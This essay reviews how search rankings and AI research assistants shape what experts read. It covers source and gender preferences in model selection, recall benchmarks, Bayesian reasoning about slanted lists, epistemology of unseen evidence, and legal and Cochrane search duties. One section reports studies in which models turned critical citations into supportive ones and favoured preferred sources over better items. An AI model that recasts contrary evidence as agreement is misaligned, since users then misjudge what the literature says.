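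Although the title refers to conclusions, the experiments measured the average direction of the documents an assistant opened, not what its written report concluded. *Cognitive Bias Signatures* is better evidence about conclusions because it graded final answers. The researchers also ranked documents in extreme orders and, for the public assistant, decided beforehand how strongly the ranking would influence its choices. The gaps therefore show what a slanted ranking could do, but they don't measure the effect of an ordinary one.

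The correction also needs improvement. On medical questions it reduced the error by only 9%. With the public assistant, a model that predicted every score without opening a document did almost as well (an error of 0.24 against 0.23). In the longer searches, a simpler method that pulled the average towards the typical answer to other questions had a smaller error (0.24 against 0.31) but was more sensitive to order. The target gives every document equal weight, so the older trial counts as much as the review that overturned it, although the method could weight documents by quality. An outsider could not easily apply the method to a commercial assistant, because the method needs a fixed pool of documents and a log of selection probabilities. The medical tests used two small language models, from 2024 and 2025.

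### Position, source and author

AI research assistants may be less likely than people to favor a source because of its place in a list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared people and language models choosing from randomly ordered lists and found low position bias in most models and higher bias in people. It also warns that when many agents can see each other's recommendations, a small bias could make them all settle on whatever was at the top early on. In tests reported in *The Synthetic Web* (2026), agents stopped searching too early and trusted misleading sources, and the paper hypothesizes that they may have relied too much on the top result.

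Models respond to features of a search result such as the website it comes from. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers. Each model searched the live web, received up to ten results, each with a title, snippet and web address, and chose which to show the user.

To separate preference for a source from the effects of position and quality, the researchers showed each list in every rotation, so that each item appeared once in every position. They compared pairs of items from different sources that met the same requirements, always at the same position. A separate model, which was not given the sources, assessed whether items met the requirements. Each source received a score, and +10 means that a model selects that source's items 10 percentage points more often than those of an average source.

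Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three areas, and these preferences were largely the same across models. In scholarly search, the most frequent source supplied 12% of the results and scored between +16 and +34 with every model. Another common source scored between −26 and −5. ScienceDirect, Elsevier's journal platform, ranged from −1 to +18.

This preference could outweigh how well an item met the requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, the models typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sources were reversed, they chose it about 2% of the time.

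Part of the effect comes from the label itself. When the researchers hid web addresses and source names, the gap between preferred and avoided sources shrank by about 12 points. They also swapped the labels on pairs of items without changing the titles or snippets. In scholarly search, the assistants were 9 to 21 points more likely to select the same text when it had a preferred source's label than when it had an avoided one's.

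The researchers then tried several ways to reduce the preference, all on shopping requests:

- Changing the training data. Models trained on examples in which an invented shop supplied the better product 80% of the time later chose that shop in 70% to 75% of evenly matched pairs. When it supplied the better product half the time, no preference developed. Balanced examples also removed most of an existing preference for Amazon.
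- Supplying missing information. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced selection of the preferred source by 3 to 28 points, which suggests that models had been guessing the price from the shop's name.
- Changing the instructions. Telling the models that the source had nothing to do with price made almost no difference. Telling them that the avoided shop was usually cheap lowered selection of the preferred one by 7 to 23 points.

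The last remedy replaces one prejudice with another, and works only if someone already knows which source the model avoids.

Preferring some sources is easier to defend in scholarship than in shopping. Physicians also trust some journals more than others, and where a paper appeared is some indication of how much weight it deserves. The study's requirements covered a paper's topic and methods but not the strength of its evidence, so a preferred source might have offered better papers. The label swap is evidence against this as a full explanation, because the text stayed the same. But the models saw only snippets and couldn't open a paper, so they had little besides the source to judge by. An assistant that reads full papers might rely less on the source.

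Authors' names can also affect selection. In *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026), four models picked the ten most relevant references from lists of 20 to 48 real papers with invented author names. GPT-4o favoured papers with male names whenever one gender outnumbered the other, and the bias grew with longer lists. The other three models showed no consistent preference for men, though in some conditions most of them favoured whichever gender was in the majority. None of the four showed a detectable bias when the list was evenly split. All four models are now old, so the results may not describe current assistants.

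### Agreement in place of criticism

An assistant that opens an unfavourable paper can still present it in different ways. Liu, Chen and colleagues studied this step with a masked-citation test, removing one citing sentence at a time from 1,746 computational linguistics papers dated 2025. They gave six language models the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side, and had each model write a replacement that cited real papers. Another model then labelled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it.

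Contrasting citations made up 19% of the human sentences and 11% to 17% of the models'. Five of the six models wrote more supporting citations than the humans did, up to 41% compared with 21%. When the original sentence was critical, the models replaced it with a supportive one in 12% to 31% of cases. One original sentence cited evidence that language models lack a working grasp of other people's minds. In its replacement, GPT-5.1 cited a different paper and wrote that language models can show such a grasp.

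A model assigned the labels, and it might rate machine-written text as friendlier than it is. To check this, three people labelled a sample of 90 human sentences and GPT-5.1's replacements. By majority vote, the share of contrasting citations fell from 26% in the human sentences to 18% in the replacements, while the share of supporting citations rose from 37% to 55%. This is good evidence that the change of tone is real, at least for GPT-5.1.

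The models also chose more highly cited papers than human authors did. For the same type of citation, their choices were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited, with the widest gap for supporting citations. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, where two models chose less famous work than people did. The main difference there was age, as human authors tended to criticise recent work while the models chose papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older.

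Live web search did not make GPT-5.1 more likely to write critical citations. It wrote contrasting citations 10.9% of the time from memory and 10.2% of the time with search, on a sample in which a third of the original sentences were critical. Giving it the full paragraph and the paper's abstract also made little difference.

Several of the models are old (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 date from 2024), and the study covers one discipline. The models also had to guess what an author meant to say from a few surrounding sentences, whereas a real assistant that has just read a critical study has more information. But if the tendency carries over, the physician's AI assistant might open the systematic review and still cite it as background, without telling her that it contradicts the trial.

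### How much of the literature assistants find

Researchers measure an assistant's recall against a list of documents that experts have already compiled. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe, for one such test. The review was based on 102 articles that contain the phrase "Spanish plume".

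Five AI tools searched for the same set of articles with identical instructions. OpenAI's Codex found the most, 42, and all five together found 57. Two of the tools then searched again with a university library login. Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Anthropic's Claude Code from 15 to 79.

Most of the articles that Claude Code and Codex missed were therefore ones they couldn't access. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals because the society's website blocked its automated requests. The website didn't block Codex, which found eight. Another database, Web of Science, searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and it returned 11 results for the phrase, compared with 183 from Google Scholar. Some older articles exist online only as scanned images, which a text search can't read.

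The benchmark may be more demanding than it needs to be, because 84 of its 102 articles mention the plume only in passing. But without controlled library access, the tools found only 4 to 12 of the 18 articles that discuss it properly.

In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) took the questions from 20 new medical reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous systematic reviews, and put them to three chatbots with web search, posing as a patient, a clinician or a researcher. The average answer cited 39% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included. GPT-5.5 cited 63%, Claude Sonnet 5 cited 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro cited 17%. Answers to self-described researchers cited slightly more (43%) than answers to clinicians (39%) or patients (36%).

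The chatbots favoured large trials. Their odds of citing a trial rose by 50% with each doubling of its size, after allowing for publication year, citation rate and free access. If a trial of 100 patients had a 50% chance of being cited, an otherwise similar trial of 400 would have a 69% chance. Size was the only clear predictor, though the chatbots also tended to cite studies with higher citation rates, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

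Large trials usually carry the most weight when reviewers combine results, so an answer that cites 39% of the studies may reflect much more than 39% of the evidence. The team did not check whether the chatbots' conclusions matched the reviews'. They also told the chatbots not to rely on systematic reviews, which an ordinary user would be unlikely to do. An assistant that found the Cochrane review would help the physician more than one that found most of the trials.

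Other tests have given lower figures. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) asked seven research agents for the papers behind a set of measurements on a heart-muscle protein. The best missed about half of the 19 papers that experts had chosen. *TaxoBench* (2026) asked agents to find the papers cited in expert surveys. The best agent in its main test found 21%. Newer agents found at most 25%, and the gain came mainly from listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

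| Documents to find | System | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| 102 articles on the Spanish plume | Codex, without library login | 41% |
| 102 articles on the Spanish plume | Codex, with library login | 80% |
| Studies in 20 Cochrane reviews | GPT-5.5, average answer | 63% |
| 19 papers on a heart-muscle protein | Best of seven agents | About half |
| Papers cited in expert surveys | Best of the newer agents | 25% |

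The figures depend heavily on the benchmark, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. The lowest come from *SciNet* (2026), which tested searches for the most novel and most disruptive papers on a subject. Among the older models included, the best recall within 50 results was 1.5% for novel papers and 4.7% for disruptive ones. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted research, lists complete coverage, faithful citation and reasoning across several papers among the problems that systems still struggle with.

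Finding every document would not guarantee a good review. When Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles, the tools cited 27, 41 and 79 of them. All three cited the four essential articles, but Codex left out five of the other 14 that discuss the plume in some depth. One synthesis included the phrase "absolute consensus", although the tools had been told not to call anything a consensus unless the articles showed it. Another described the plume as warm and moist, repeating an error found in several of the articles. The original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer.

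### The case that assistants search more widely

These tests compare assistants with the results of long expert searches. A busy physician is unlikely to search as thoroughly as a Cochrane reviewer. In Westbrook's experiment, clinicians opened between four and five documents per question. An average GPT-5.5 answer cited about 16 studies, 65% of which the Cochrane reviewers had also included. By that comparison, the assistant gives a physician far more of the relevant evidence than she would probably have found herself.

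Assistants can also find papers that a word search would miss. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a system that starts from a few papers and follows the citations to and from them. On one topic, it went from 8 papers to about 100, including some that share few words with the query. The same technique could lead a lawyer to the 1950s decision on "servicemen" and "fallout" if a later decision on her list cites it.

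People also choose sources narrowly. In the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of the citations the team could trace, compared with at most 1.6% for any model. Some of those citations are sensible, since researchers often know their collaborators' work best, but a model has no collaborators to favour. Kusumegi and colleagues found a change in reading among Bing's visitors that also points towards wider search.

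*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compared literature searches by human experts and three AI tools for a set of research projects. The experts found 194 papers, while the tools produced 701 references between them. The researchers checked whether each reference existed and was relevant, and put relevant papers that the experts had missed in a separate category. They concluded that the tools relied heavily on keywords and so listed works of no use to the researchers, but also covered closely related topics more fully. The totals overstate the difference because the 701 references come from three lists that may overlap and include irrelevant works.

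The argument is strongest for one expert who would otherwise read only a few results, and weaker for a profession whose members all ask the same assistant. When Liu, Jin and colleagues put the same question to GPT-5.5 repeatedly, the Cochrane studies cited in any two answers had an average overlap of 0.80, meaning that four fifths of the studies cited in either answer appeared in both. Mart's six legal databases, by contrast, returned very few of the same cases. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less consistent than GPT-5.5, at 0.61 and 0.56. Their lower consistency makes any single answer less dependable, but it also makes two physicians who ask the same question more likely to see different studies.

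## What an expert may infer from a ranked list

A physician who reads three results and an AI assistant that opens five papers both draw a conclusion from part of the evidence. How well that part supports the conclusion depends on how the tool selected it. In simple cases where the searcher knows the ranking rule, probability theory can be used to calculate the support exactly. Searchers usually do not know the rule, and philosophers disagree about what they are then justified in believing.

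### Three favourable studies out of ten

Suppose ten studies have tested whether a drug prevents relapse. Five found that it does and five found that it does not. A physician who doesn't know about this split initially thinks the drug is as likely to work as not, and that any one study has a 70% chance of being right. She reads the top three results, and all three favour the drug.

An expert judging whether a drug works can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to change her mind. She multiplies her starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what she saw if the drug works, divided by its probability if the drug does not.

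If the top three are a random draw from the ten, the chance that all of them favour the drug is 0.7³ = 34.3% if it works and 0.3³ = 2.7% if it doesn't. The ratio is 12.7, so even odds become 12.7 to 1 and her confidence rises from 50% to 93%.

Now suppose that favourable studies attract more clicks and citations, and that the tool weights popularity so heavily that it ranks every favourable study above every unfavourable one. The top three will then all be favourable whenever at least three of the ten are. This has a 99.8% chance of happening if the drug works and a 61.7% chance if it doesn't, because even a useless drug gets some favourable studies by luck. The first chance is only 1.6 times the second, so her confidence should rise to 62%.

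| What she knows | Chance of seeing this if the drug works | Chance if it does not | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three favourable, random order | 34.3% | 2.7% | 93% |
| Top three favourable, favourable studies listed first | 99.8% | 61.7% | 62% |
| Top three favourable, either order equally likely | 67.1% | 32.2% | 68% |
| All ten studies, split five and five | 10.3% | 10.3% | 50% |

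She reads the same three abstracts in the first three rows, and each accurately reports what its study found. If she ends up 93% confident after a search that ranked by popularity, her only mistake is to ignore how the tool ranked the studies. She has to consider the probability that this tool would put three favourable studies on top, rather than the probability that three studies would be favourable.

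A random draw can mislead her too, because with five studies on each side, three random results will all be favourable one time in twelve. But the popularity ranking misleads her every time, and in the same direction as everyone else who types the same query.

The third row is closest to practice, because vendors seldom disclose their ranking weights. If she initially thinks the two orders equally likely, her confidence after seeing the results should be 68%. This is below the midpoint between 93% and 62% because three favourable results make it more likely that the list is slanted.

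A searcher who knows the ranking rule can learn a lot from a slanted list. Suppose she reads on and finds that the fourth and fifth results are favourable and the sixth is not. If favourable studies come first, the remaining four must also be unfavourable, so the split is five and five and her confidence returns to 50%. If the order were random, the same six abstracts would justify 97% confidence.

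Real rankings are less lopsided than this, so the right correction is usually smaller. The example also treats the studies as independent, which makes the 93% too high if, say, the same team ran all three.

### When nothing contrary appears

As the hexamethonium case showed, finding no contrary evidence means little if the search would have missed it anyway. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a good study against the drug exists, and that the tool would show such a study on the first page 90% of the time. In 100 such searches, 50 have no contrary study to find and 5 miss one that exists. By Bayes' rule, a first page without a contrary study therefore leaves a 9% chance (5 in 55) that one exists. If the tool would show it only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44% (40 in 90).

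Specialists and generalists differ most in what they may infer from a ranked list. Suppose a specialist treats a disease every week and knows the main papers on a drug for it, while a generalist sees two such patients a year and has read none of those papers. Both run the same search and see the same three favourable results.

The specialist learns almost nothing from the list, since she has already read the studies on it. If it includes no contrary study, she can also reason that she would probably have heard of one from colleagues, conferences or journals. If a contrary study would have reached her through those sources 70% of the time and through the tool 20% of the time, independently, the chance that she has missed one falls to 19%. For the generalist, who has only the tool, the chance stays at 44%.

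The specialist's other sources are also selective. The researchers who cited each other's papers on beta amyloid in muscle knew their field's main papers, but many of their reference lists omitted the contrary studies. If her colleagues pass on mostly favourable studies, her 70% is too high.

### Selective sharing

Companies have exploited this effect. In 1954 the US tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models one part of the industry's strategy, selective sharing, which means promoting independent research that happens to suit the promoter.

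Their simulation has three kinds of participant:

- Scientists choose between two treatments. Treatment A is known to succeed half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, succeeding for example 55% of the time, but nobody knows whether it is better or worse than A. In each round, the scientists who favour B try it on a number of patients, share the results with their contacts and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
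- Policy makers start out sceptical of B. They run no tests and update on the results of some or all of the scientists.
- One propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policy makers only those that happen to favour A.

The propagandist invents nothing and has no influence on the scientists. Yet in many runs the scientists became more than 99% confident in the better treatment while the policy makers became nearly certain of the worse one. Without the propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

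The propagandist depends on honest studies that reach the wrong answer by chance. By the paper's formula, if B succeeds 55% of the time, it will fail more often than it succeeds in 26% of studies with 10 patients, about 13% of studies with 100, and fewer than 0.1% of studies with 1,000. Weatherall and colleagues accordingly found that policy makers were hard to mislead when scientists ran large studies, when B was much better than A, or when each policy maker listened to many scientists.

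Adding scientists often made things worse if each policy maker still listened to the same number of them, because more studies gave the propagandist more chance results to share. A longer list of search results has the same effect on someone who reads only the top results. If the physician's slanted tool had 30 studies to draw on, the chance that the top three favoured a useless drug would be 99.8%, and reading them should leave her 50% confident that the drug works.

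A search tool's selection of results can mislead people even if no one intends it to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported two results at random, and never faster. A tool that always put one supporting and one opposing study on the first page would have the same flaw on any question where the evidence is lopsided. Showing the searcher how many studies fall on each side would help her more.

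The model's policy makers make the mistake that took the physician to 93%, updating on what the propagandist sends as if it were an ordinary sample. Weatherall and colleagues describe them as rational, but a policy maker who knew the propagandist's habits would give these results little weight. The researchers accept that people might adjust in this way, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided. The policy makers could also count a result twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. When the researchers prevented this, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern remained. A simulation like this shows that selection alone can mislead careful people, but it doesn't estimate how often search tools do so.

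### Evidence one does not have

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argued in 2015 that evidence people haven't seen can make it unreasonable for them to keep a belief. In one of his examples, a man who once studied the economics of government spending searches for recent work and gets thousands of results. His old reasoning still looks sound to him, but he now knows there is a lot of research he hasn't read, some of it against his view.

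Fantl (2020) summarises the argument in a review of Ballantyne's *Knowing Our Limits*. Controversial questions usually have a lot of evidence on both sides. Unless someone is a serious expert, there is probably contrary evidence that she hasn't read and couldn't answer. Once she realises this, she should be less confident, unless she has a reason to disregard that evidence, such as knowing that a tobacco company paid for it. Often she has no such reason.

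How much an expert can infer from the papers she has read depends on how likely the unread ones are to disagree, not on how many there are. Everyone has read only a fraction of the research on almost anything, but a physician who has read three of the thousands of papers on insulin has no reason to doubt that it lowers blood sugar.

Ballantyne also asks whether a person's evidence is a fair sample, meaning that every possible sample of the same size was equally likely. No ranked list meets this standard, but it seems the wrong one for a physician, who needs a sample that supports the same conclusion as the whole literature. Three papers chosen at random from PubMed's matches would usually be worse evidence than a list that starts with a good systematic review.

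Fantl thinks Ballantyne overlooks that a person's total evidence may justify a belief even if she can't answer a particular objection. For example, someone may be unable to find the error in a trick proof that 2 = 1, such as a hidden division by zero. She can still be sure there is one, because everything else she knows counts against the conclusion.

The specialist can use this defence for the drug if she knows the studies well, and she probably also counts as one of Ballantyne's serious experts. The generalist can use it for insulin but not for the drug, and she may not know which kind of question she is asking. Three agreeing results at the top of a list look the same whether the literature is unanimous or evenly split, so she can't tell from them whether she should worry about contrary studies.

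### What the expert should have known

Some philosophers hold that a belief also depends on what other people may expect of the person who holds it. In *Should have known*, Goldberg (2017) argues that a person should have known something if she does not know it and others have legitimate expectations about what she knows that she could meet only by knowing it. Such expectations often come from a role, as when patients expect their doctor to keep up with her field.

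Goldberg holds that a person can be someone who should have known something even if her evidence at the time gave her no way of knowing it. He separates this from blame, so a physician with a good excuse for missing the systematic review might still be someone who should have known about it.

According to Benton's *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, Goldberg holds that a belief can be no more justified than it is on the evidence the person has, and no more justified than it would be if she added the evidence she should have had. The physician who knows that her tool lists favourable studies first may be 62% confident on the evidence she has. If her role required her to know all ten studies, she can justifiably be at most 50% confident, although she has never seen the other seven.

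Benton objects that, if justification works like probability, this gets the timing wrong. The expert's justification has already fallen to 50% before she reads the contrary studies, so reading them doesn't lower it further, even though reading contrary evidence is what should lower it. He also argues that not every reasonable expectation creates an obligation. If a professor always returns her referee reports within a week, editors will come to expect it, but she breaks no rule by taking two.

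*Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* raises a different objection, that a standard based on social expectations lets bad social norms decide what people ought to believe. If everyone in a profession stops at the first page of search results, for example, colleagues may come to expect no more, and a physician who misses a review on the second page has then met the standard. Goldberg can answer that only legitimate expectations count, but then he needs a test of legitimacy other than custom.

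In *Unpossessed evidence revisited* (2024), Goldberg argues that unseen evidence of this kind either does not affect whether a person knows something or removes her knowledge by removing her justification. He acknowledges that the second view is a minority position.

The standard is higher for the specialist than for the generalist, which reverses the results so far. A specialist who hasn't heard of the review fails to meet the standard even if her search was reasonable, because her patients rely on her to know about it. The generalist's patients may expect her only to know the current guideline, or to refer them to someone who knows more.

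The 62% and 50% figures seem to concern separate questions. The first is what the physician could reasonably conclude from what she saw, and the second is what a patient could rely on if the physician had done everything her role requires. Goldberg treats both as limits on one belief, but separating them avoids Benton's objection about timing and still lets us criticise the physician for not knowing.

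### The duty to check a secret filter

In *Justified Belief in a Digital Age*, Miller and Record (2013) argue that not knowing how a search engine filters its results weakens the beliefs people form from them. They reason as follows:

1. A belief is justified to the extent that the person formed it responsibly, by doing what her situation required and allowed in order to reach the truth.
2. She is usually responsible for finding out, as far as she can, whether her information is biased or incomplete.
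3. She can't do this by inspecting the search engine, because the company keeps its workings secret.
4. She can do it by consulting other sources, and this is usually easy.
5. If she relies on the filtered results alone, her belief will therefore usually fall short.

What counts as responsible changes with the available technology. Miller and Record give the example of sprint races, which judges once decided by eye. After photo-finish cameras became available, that was no longer enough in a close race. PubMed lets physicians limit a search to systematic reviews, so by the same reasoning, a physician who has a minute to do this but doesn't has not searched responsibly.

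Evidentialists, who hold that justification depends only on the evidence a person has, reject the second step. The leading evidentialists Earl Conee and Richard Feldman say that any duty to look for more evidence is moral or practical and does not affect whether a belief is justified. Miller and Record reply with the case of a scientist who hopes to find a biological reason why boys outscore girls in mathematics, and so never looks seriously at cultural explanations. His belief may fit the evidence he has, but he has made it hard for himself to find the truth.

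Evidentialists can say more about the physician than this reply suggests. If she knows that popularity decides the order, that fact is part of her evidence and lowers her justified confidence from 93% to 62%, even if she has no duty to search. The two views differ when she has no idea that the order might be slanted. An evidentialist may then have to call her 93% confidence justified, whereas Miller and Record think such ignorance is usually her own fault.

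Their main example is personalised web search, in which two people who type the same words get different results. None of the signals that the National Library of Medicine describes for PubMed's Best Match ranking concerns the individual user. This removes the worry that results are tailored to the searcher, but it also means that a colleague who repeats the search will see the same slanted list. Sorting by date, using a different database or searching for "no benefit" would each test the list better than repeating the search.

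Miller and Record limit the duty to what is practicable given a person's skills, time and tools. The specialist has done most of the checking and is competent to do more, so they would allow that she may face a higher standard. The generalist can still look for a guideline or a systematic review. If she has no time even for that, they advise her to suspend judgement, or to believe only that these three studies favour the drug. That is sound advice about belief, but she may have a patient who needs a prescription today.

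### Relying on a process one does not understand

People often rely on tools they can't explain, and seem justified in doing so. A nurse doesn't need to know how a digital thermometer works to believe its reading. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the person understands the process. *Appraising Black-Boxed Technology* makes a related case about web devices, and describes four broad kinds of reasons for trust that users can acquire without inspecting how a device works.

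This is a good reply to the claim that secrecy alone makes search results unusable. Whether it justifies a physician's conclusion depends on what the tool does reliably. In Mart's test, two thirds of Westlaw's top ten results were relevant, so a lawyer has some reason to think a high-ranked case is about her question. It doesn't follow that the top cases show which side the law favors.

A high rank means only that a document scored well on the ranking rule. Narayanan argues that people mistake it for a claim by the search engine that the content is true.

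Studies of clinicians suggest that searching, from typing a query to reaching an answer, is much less reliable than a thermometer. In the experiments by Westbrook and van der Vegt, participants were right only about half the time after searching. The questions may have been harder than those of an ordinary day, but given these results, a reliabilist can't say that a belief is justified just because it came from a search.

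A searcher seldom finds out when her tool has missed something important, so she can be satisfied with it for years without knowing how often this happens. A nurse, by contrast, finds out when a thermometer is wrong because the patient feels cold to the touch or a second thermometer disagrees.

A specialist can test a tool's ranking by searching for a question whose main papers she knows and checking which of them appear on the first page and which side they favour. A generalist can't do this for the question she needs answered, but she can ask a specialist or medical librarian who has tested the tool in that field, or try it on a subject she does know. A good result there is some reason to trust the tool elsewhere, though a weak one if her own subject has a settled literature and the new question does not.

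## Professional duties and the aims of ranking

Philosophers disagree about how far an expert must look beyond the results in front of her. Professional bodies have written rules that answer part of this question. Some require a more thorough search than others, and the strictest require more than any first page of results can provide.

### What lawyers owe

The American Bar Association, a national organisation of US lawyers, publishes model rules of conduct, which the states adopt in their own versions and enforce. Its *Rule 1.1* (2023) requires a lawyer to have the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". *Competence*, an annotated edition of the rule, explains that US lawyers had no explicit duty of competence until states began to adopt an earlier code after 1970, and that the code did not define competence.

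Rule 1.1 sets no level of recall. The official comment, reproduced in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.1 Competence* (2006), lists factors for judging a lawyer's competence, including how complex and specialised the matter is, how much study she can give it, and whether she could consult someone who knows the field. Her methods are judged against those of competent practitioners, and she is expected to do more work when more is at stake. A lawyer contesting a parking fine may stop searching much sooner than one defending a company against a claim for millions.

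Rule 3.3(a)(2) more specifically forbids a lawyer to knowingly withhold from a court a precedent from the controlling jurisdiction that she knows is directly adverse to her client and that her opponent has not cited. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* has the same wording. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority*, the ABA's ethics committee recognised this duty in 1935 and added in 1949 that the test is whether the court should clearly consider the decision. After disclosing the precedent, the lawyer may argue that it is wrong or does not apply.

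The disclosure rule covers few documents. The North Carolina State Bar, asked whether lawyers must disclose rulings by courts of the same or a lower level, answered that the duty concerns authority that controls the court hearing the case. Under the comment published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, a lawyer need not give a neutral account of the law but must recognise that pertinent authorities exist.

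Because Rule 3.3 applies only to lawyers who act "knowingly," a lawyer who never finds an adverse precedent does not break it, however easy the precedent was to find. Susan Saab Fortney, a law professor interviewed by the ABA Journal, defends this limit because regulators would otherwise face difficult questions of proof. Even with it, they can seldom show what a lawyer knew. In one Alaska case, the lawyer's knowledge was easy to infer because the lawyer had been the attorney of record in the leading precedent that was left out.

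In the earlier example, a 1950s decision on "servicemen" and "fallout" governs the lawyer's question about soldiers and radiation. If her tool lists that decision on the first page and it hurts her client, she must disclose it. If the tool lists it on the sixth page and she stops at the second, Rule 3.3 does not apply and she is held only to the looser test of Rule 1.1. Whether or not she meets that test, the court lacks the precedent, so the disclosure rule is only as effective as lawyers' searches.

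### What researchers and reviewers owe

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, which sets ethical standards for medical research on people, requires researchers to base such research on a thorough knowledge of the scientific literature and other relevant sources of information. It does not specify how many databases to search. But the requirement is meant to protect volunteers, so a search has to find warnings, which the search before the hexamethonium experiment failed to do. Such warnings may be few, old and worded differently from recent papers.

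Cochrane, whose reviews were the chatbot benchmark described earlier, has the most explicit rules. In *Searching for studies (C24-C38)*, it tells reviewers to make searches "as extensive as possible", partly to reduce publication bias, the distortion that arises when some results are more likely to be published than others. Reviewers must search at least three bibliographic sources (Cochrane's own register of trials, MEDLINE and, if they have access, Embase). They must also search trial registers, check the reference lists of the studies they include, and rerun the searches within twelve months before publication. They must record the process in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

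Cochrane's *MECIR Standards* (August 2023, revised April 2024) require reviewers to "maximize sensitivity whilst striving for reasonable precision", where sensitivity is the medical term for recall. An older edition of Cochrane's handbook accepted that this might mean relatively low precision.

None of these texts is written for a physician who looks up a treatment between appointments. She owes her patient competent care, which may require only a search that finds one sound, current answer.

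### A first page that is nine-tenths right

PubMed's engineers trained Best Match to raise NDCG and tested it on clicks among the first 20 results or fewer. Both measures favor rankings that put good results near the top.

Suppose that sixty decisions bear on the lawyer's question and nine of her first ten results are among them. Precision is 9/10, or 90%, but recall is 9/60, or 15%. She would reasonably think that the tool works well, because she sees only one irrelevant case. Even if all ten results were relevant, recall would be only 10/60, or 17%.

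If a search is equally likely to find each relevant document, its recall is also the chance that it finds any particular one. The binding decision from the 1950s would then have a 15% chance of being among the nine. Its real chance is lower if the tool matches only words.

Reading further down the results raises recall by an amount that depends on what the engineers optimised. In the invented figures below, tool A matches the lawyer's words closely. Tool B also searches for related words such as "servicemen" and "exposure", which brings in more irrelevant cases near the top of the results and more relevant ones further down.

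| Results read | Relevant cases, tool A | Precision | Recall | Relevant cases, tool B | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 15% | 6 | 60% | 10% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 50% | 54 | 54% | 90% |

Engineers who judge the tools by the first page will choose A, but a lawyer prepared to read 100 results is much better off with B. Medical searching has the same trade-off. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* explains that broad terms bring in many irrelevant records, while a few precise terms miss studies with vague descriptions.

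The problem comes from errors in estimating relevance, not from ranking itself. If a tool could list documents by their true probability of relevance, as Robertson's principle requires, nobody would have to choose between A and B. Actual systems only estimate these probabilities, and engineers who check the estimates mainly at the top of the list, using clicks from people who seldom looked further down, have little reason to get the rest right.

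### Lawyers who thought they had 75%

The best-known measurement of what lawyers miss comes from *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, in which Blair and Maron (1985) tested STAIRS, IBM's full-text search system, on just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that a company had assembled to defend itself in court. In *STAIRS Redux*, Blair (1996) described the case as a $237 million lawsuit over the building of San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system.

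The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned these into queries, and the lawyers graded the documents that came back as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. If a lawyer wanted more, the paralegals revised the query and searched again. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents and, according to Blair, all of the vital ones. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had met the 75% target.

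Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents the searches had missed. Reading all 40,000 documents for every request was impossible, and a random sample would have contained too few relevant ones. They therefore looked at documents that partly matched the original queries. If a query required the words A, B, C and D, they formed sets of documents that contained some of the four but not all, which gives 14 separate sets. They drew random samples from these sets, and the lawyers graded the samples without knowing that they came from outside their own results.

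On the 40 requests Blair and Maron scored, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. Only one request reached 75% recall, the level the lawyers thought they had achieved. True recall was probably lower, because Blair and Maron looked for missed documents only where they expected to find many.

The lawyers had been careful. They could request as many revisions as they liked, and they graded documents almost identically when Blair and Maron sent them the same sets again. When a lawyer repeated five of the searches at the terminal, average recall was 15%, against 11% for the paralegals, a difference that chance could explain. But the lawyers could see only precision, not recall. Four in five of the documents they received were useful, which looked like success. Blair quotes the information scientist Don Swanson, who in 1960 called this the "fallacy of abundance": finding so much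 on a subject creates the illusion that little remains hidden.

The searches failed mostly because the missed documents used different words from the queries. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" and relevant names. Some documents referred to an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. In another search, a device appeared under five names. Blair and Maron found the fifth after more than 40 hours at the terminal and stopped there because they had run out of time.

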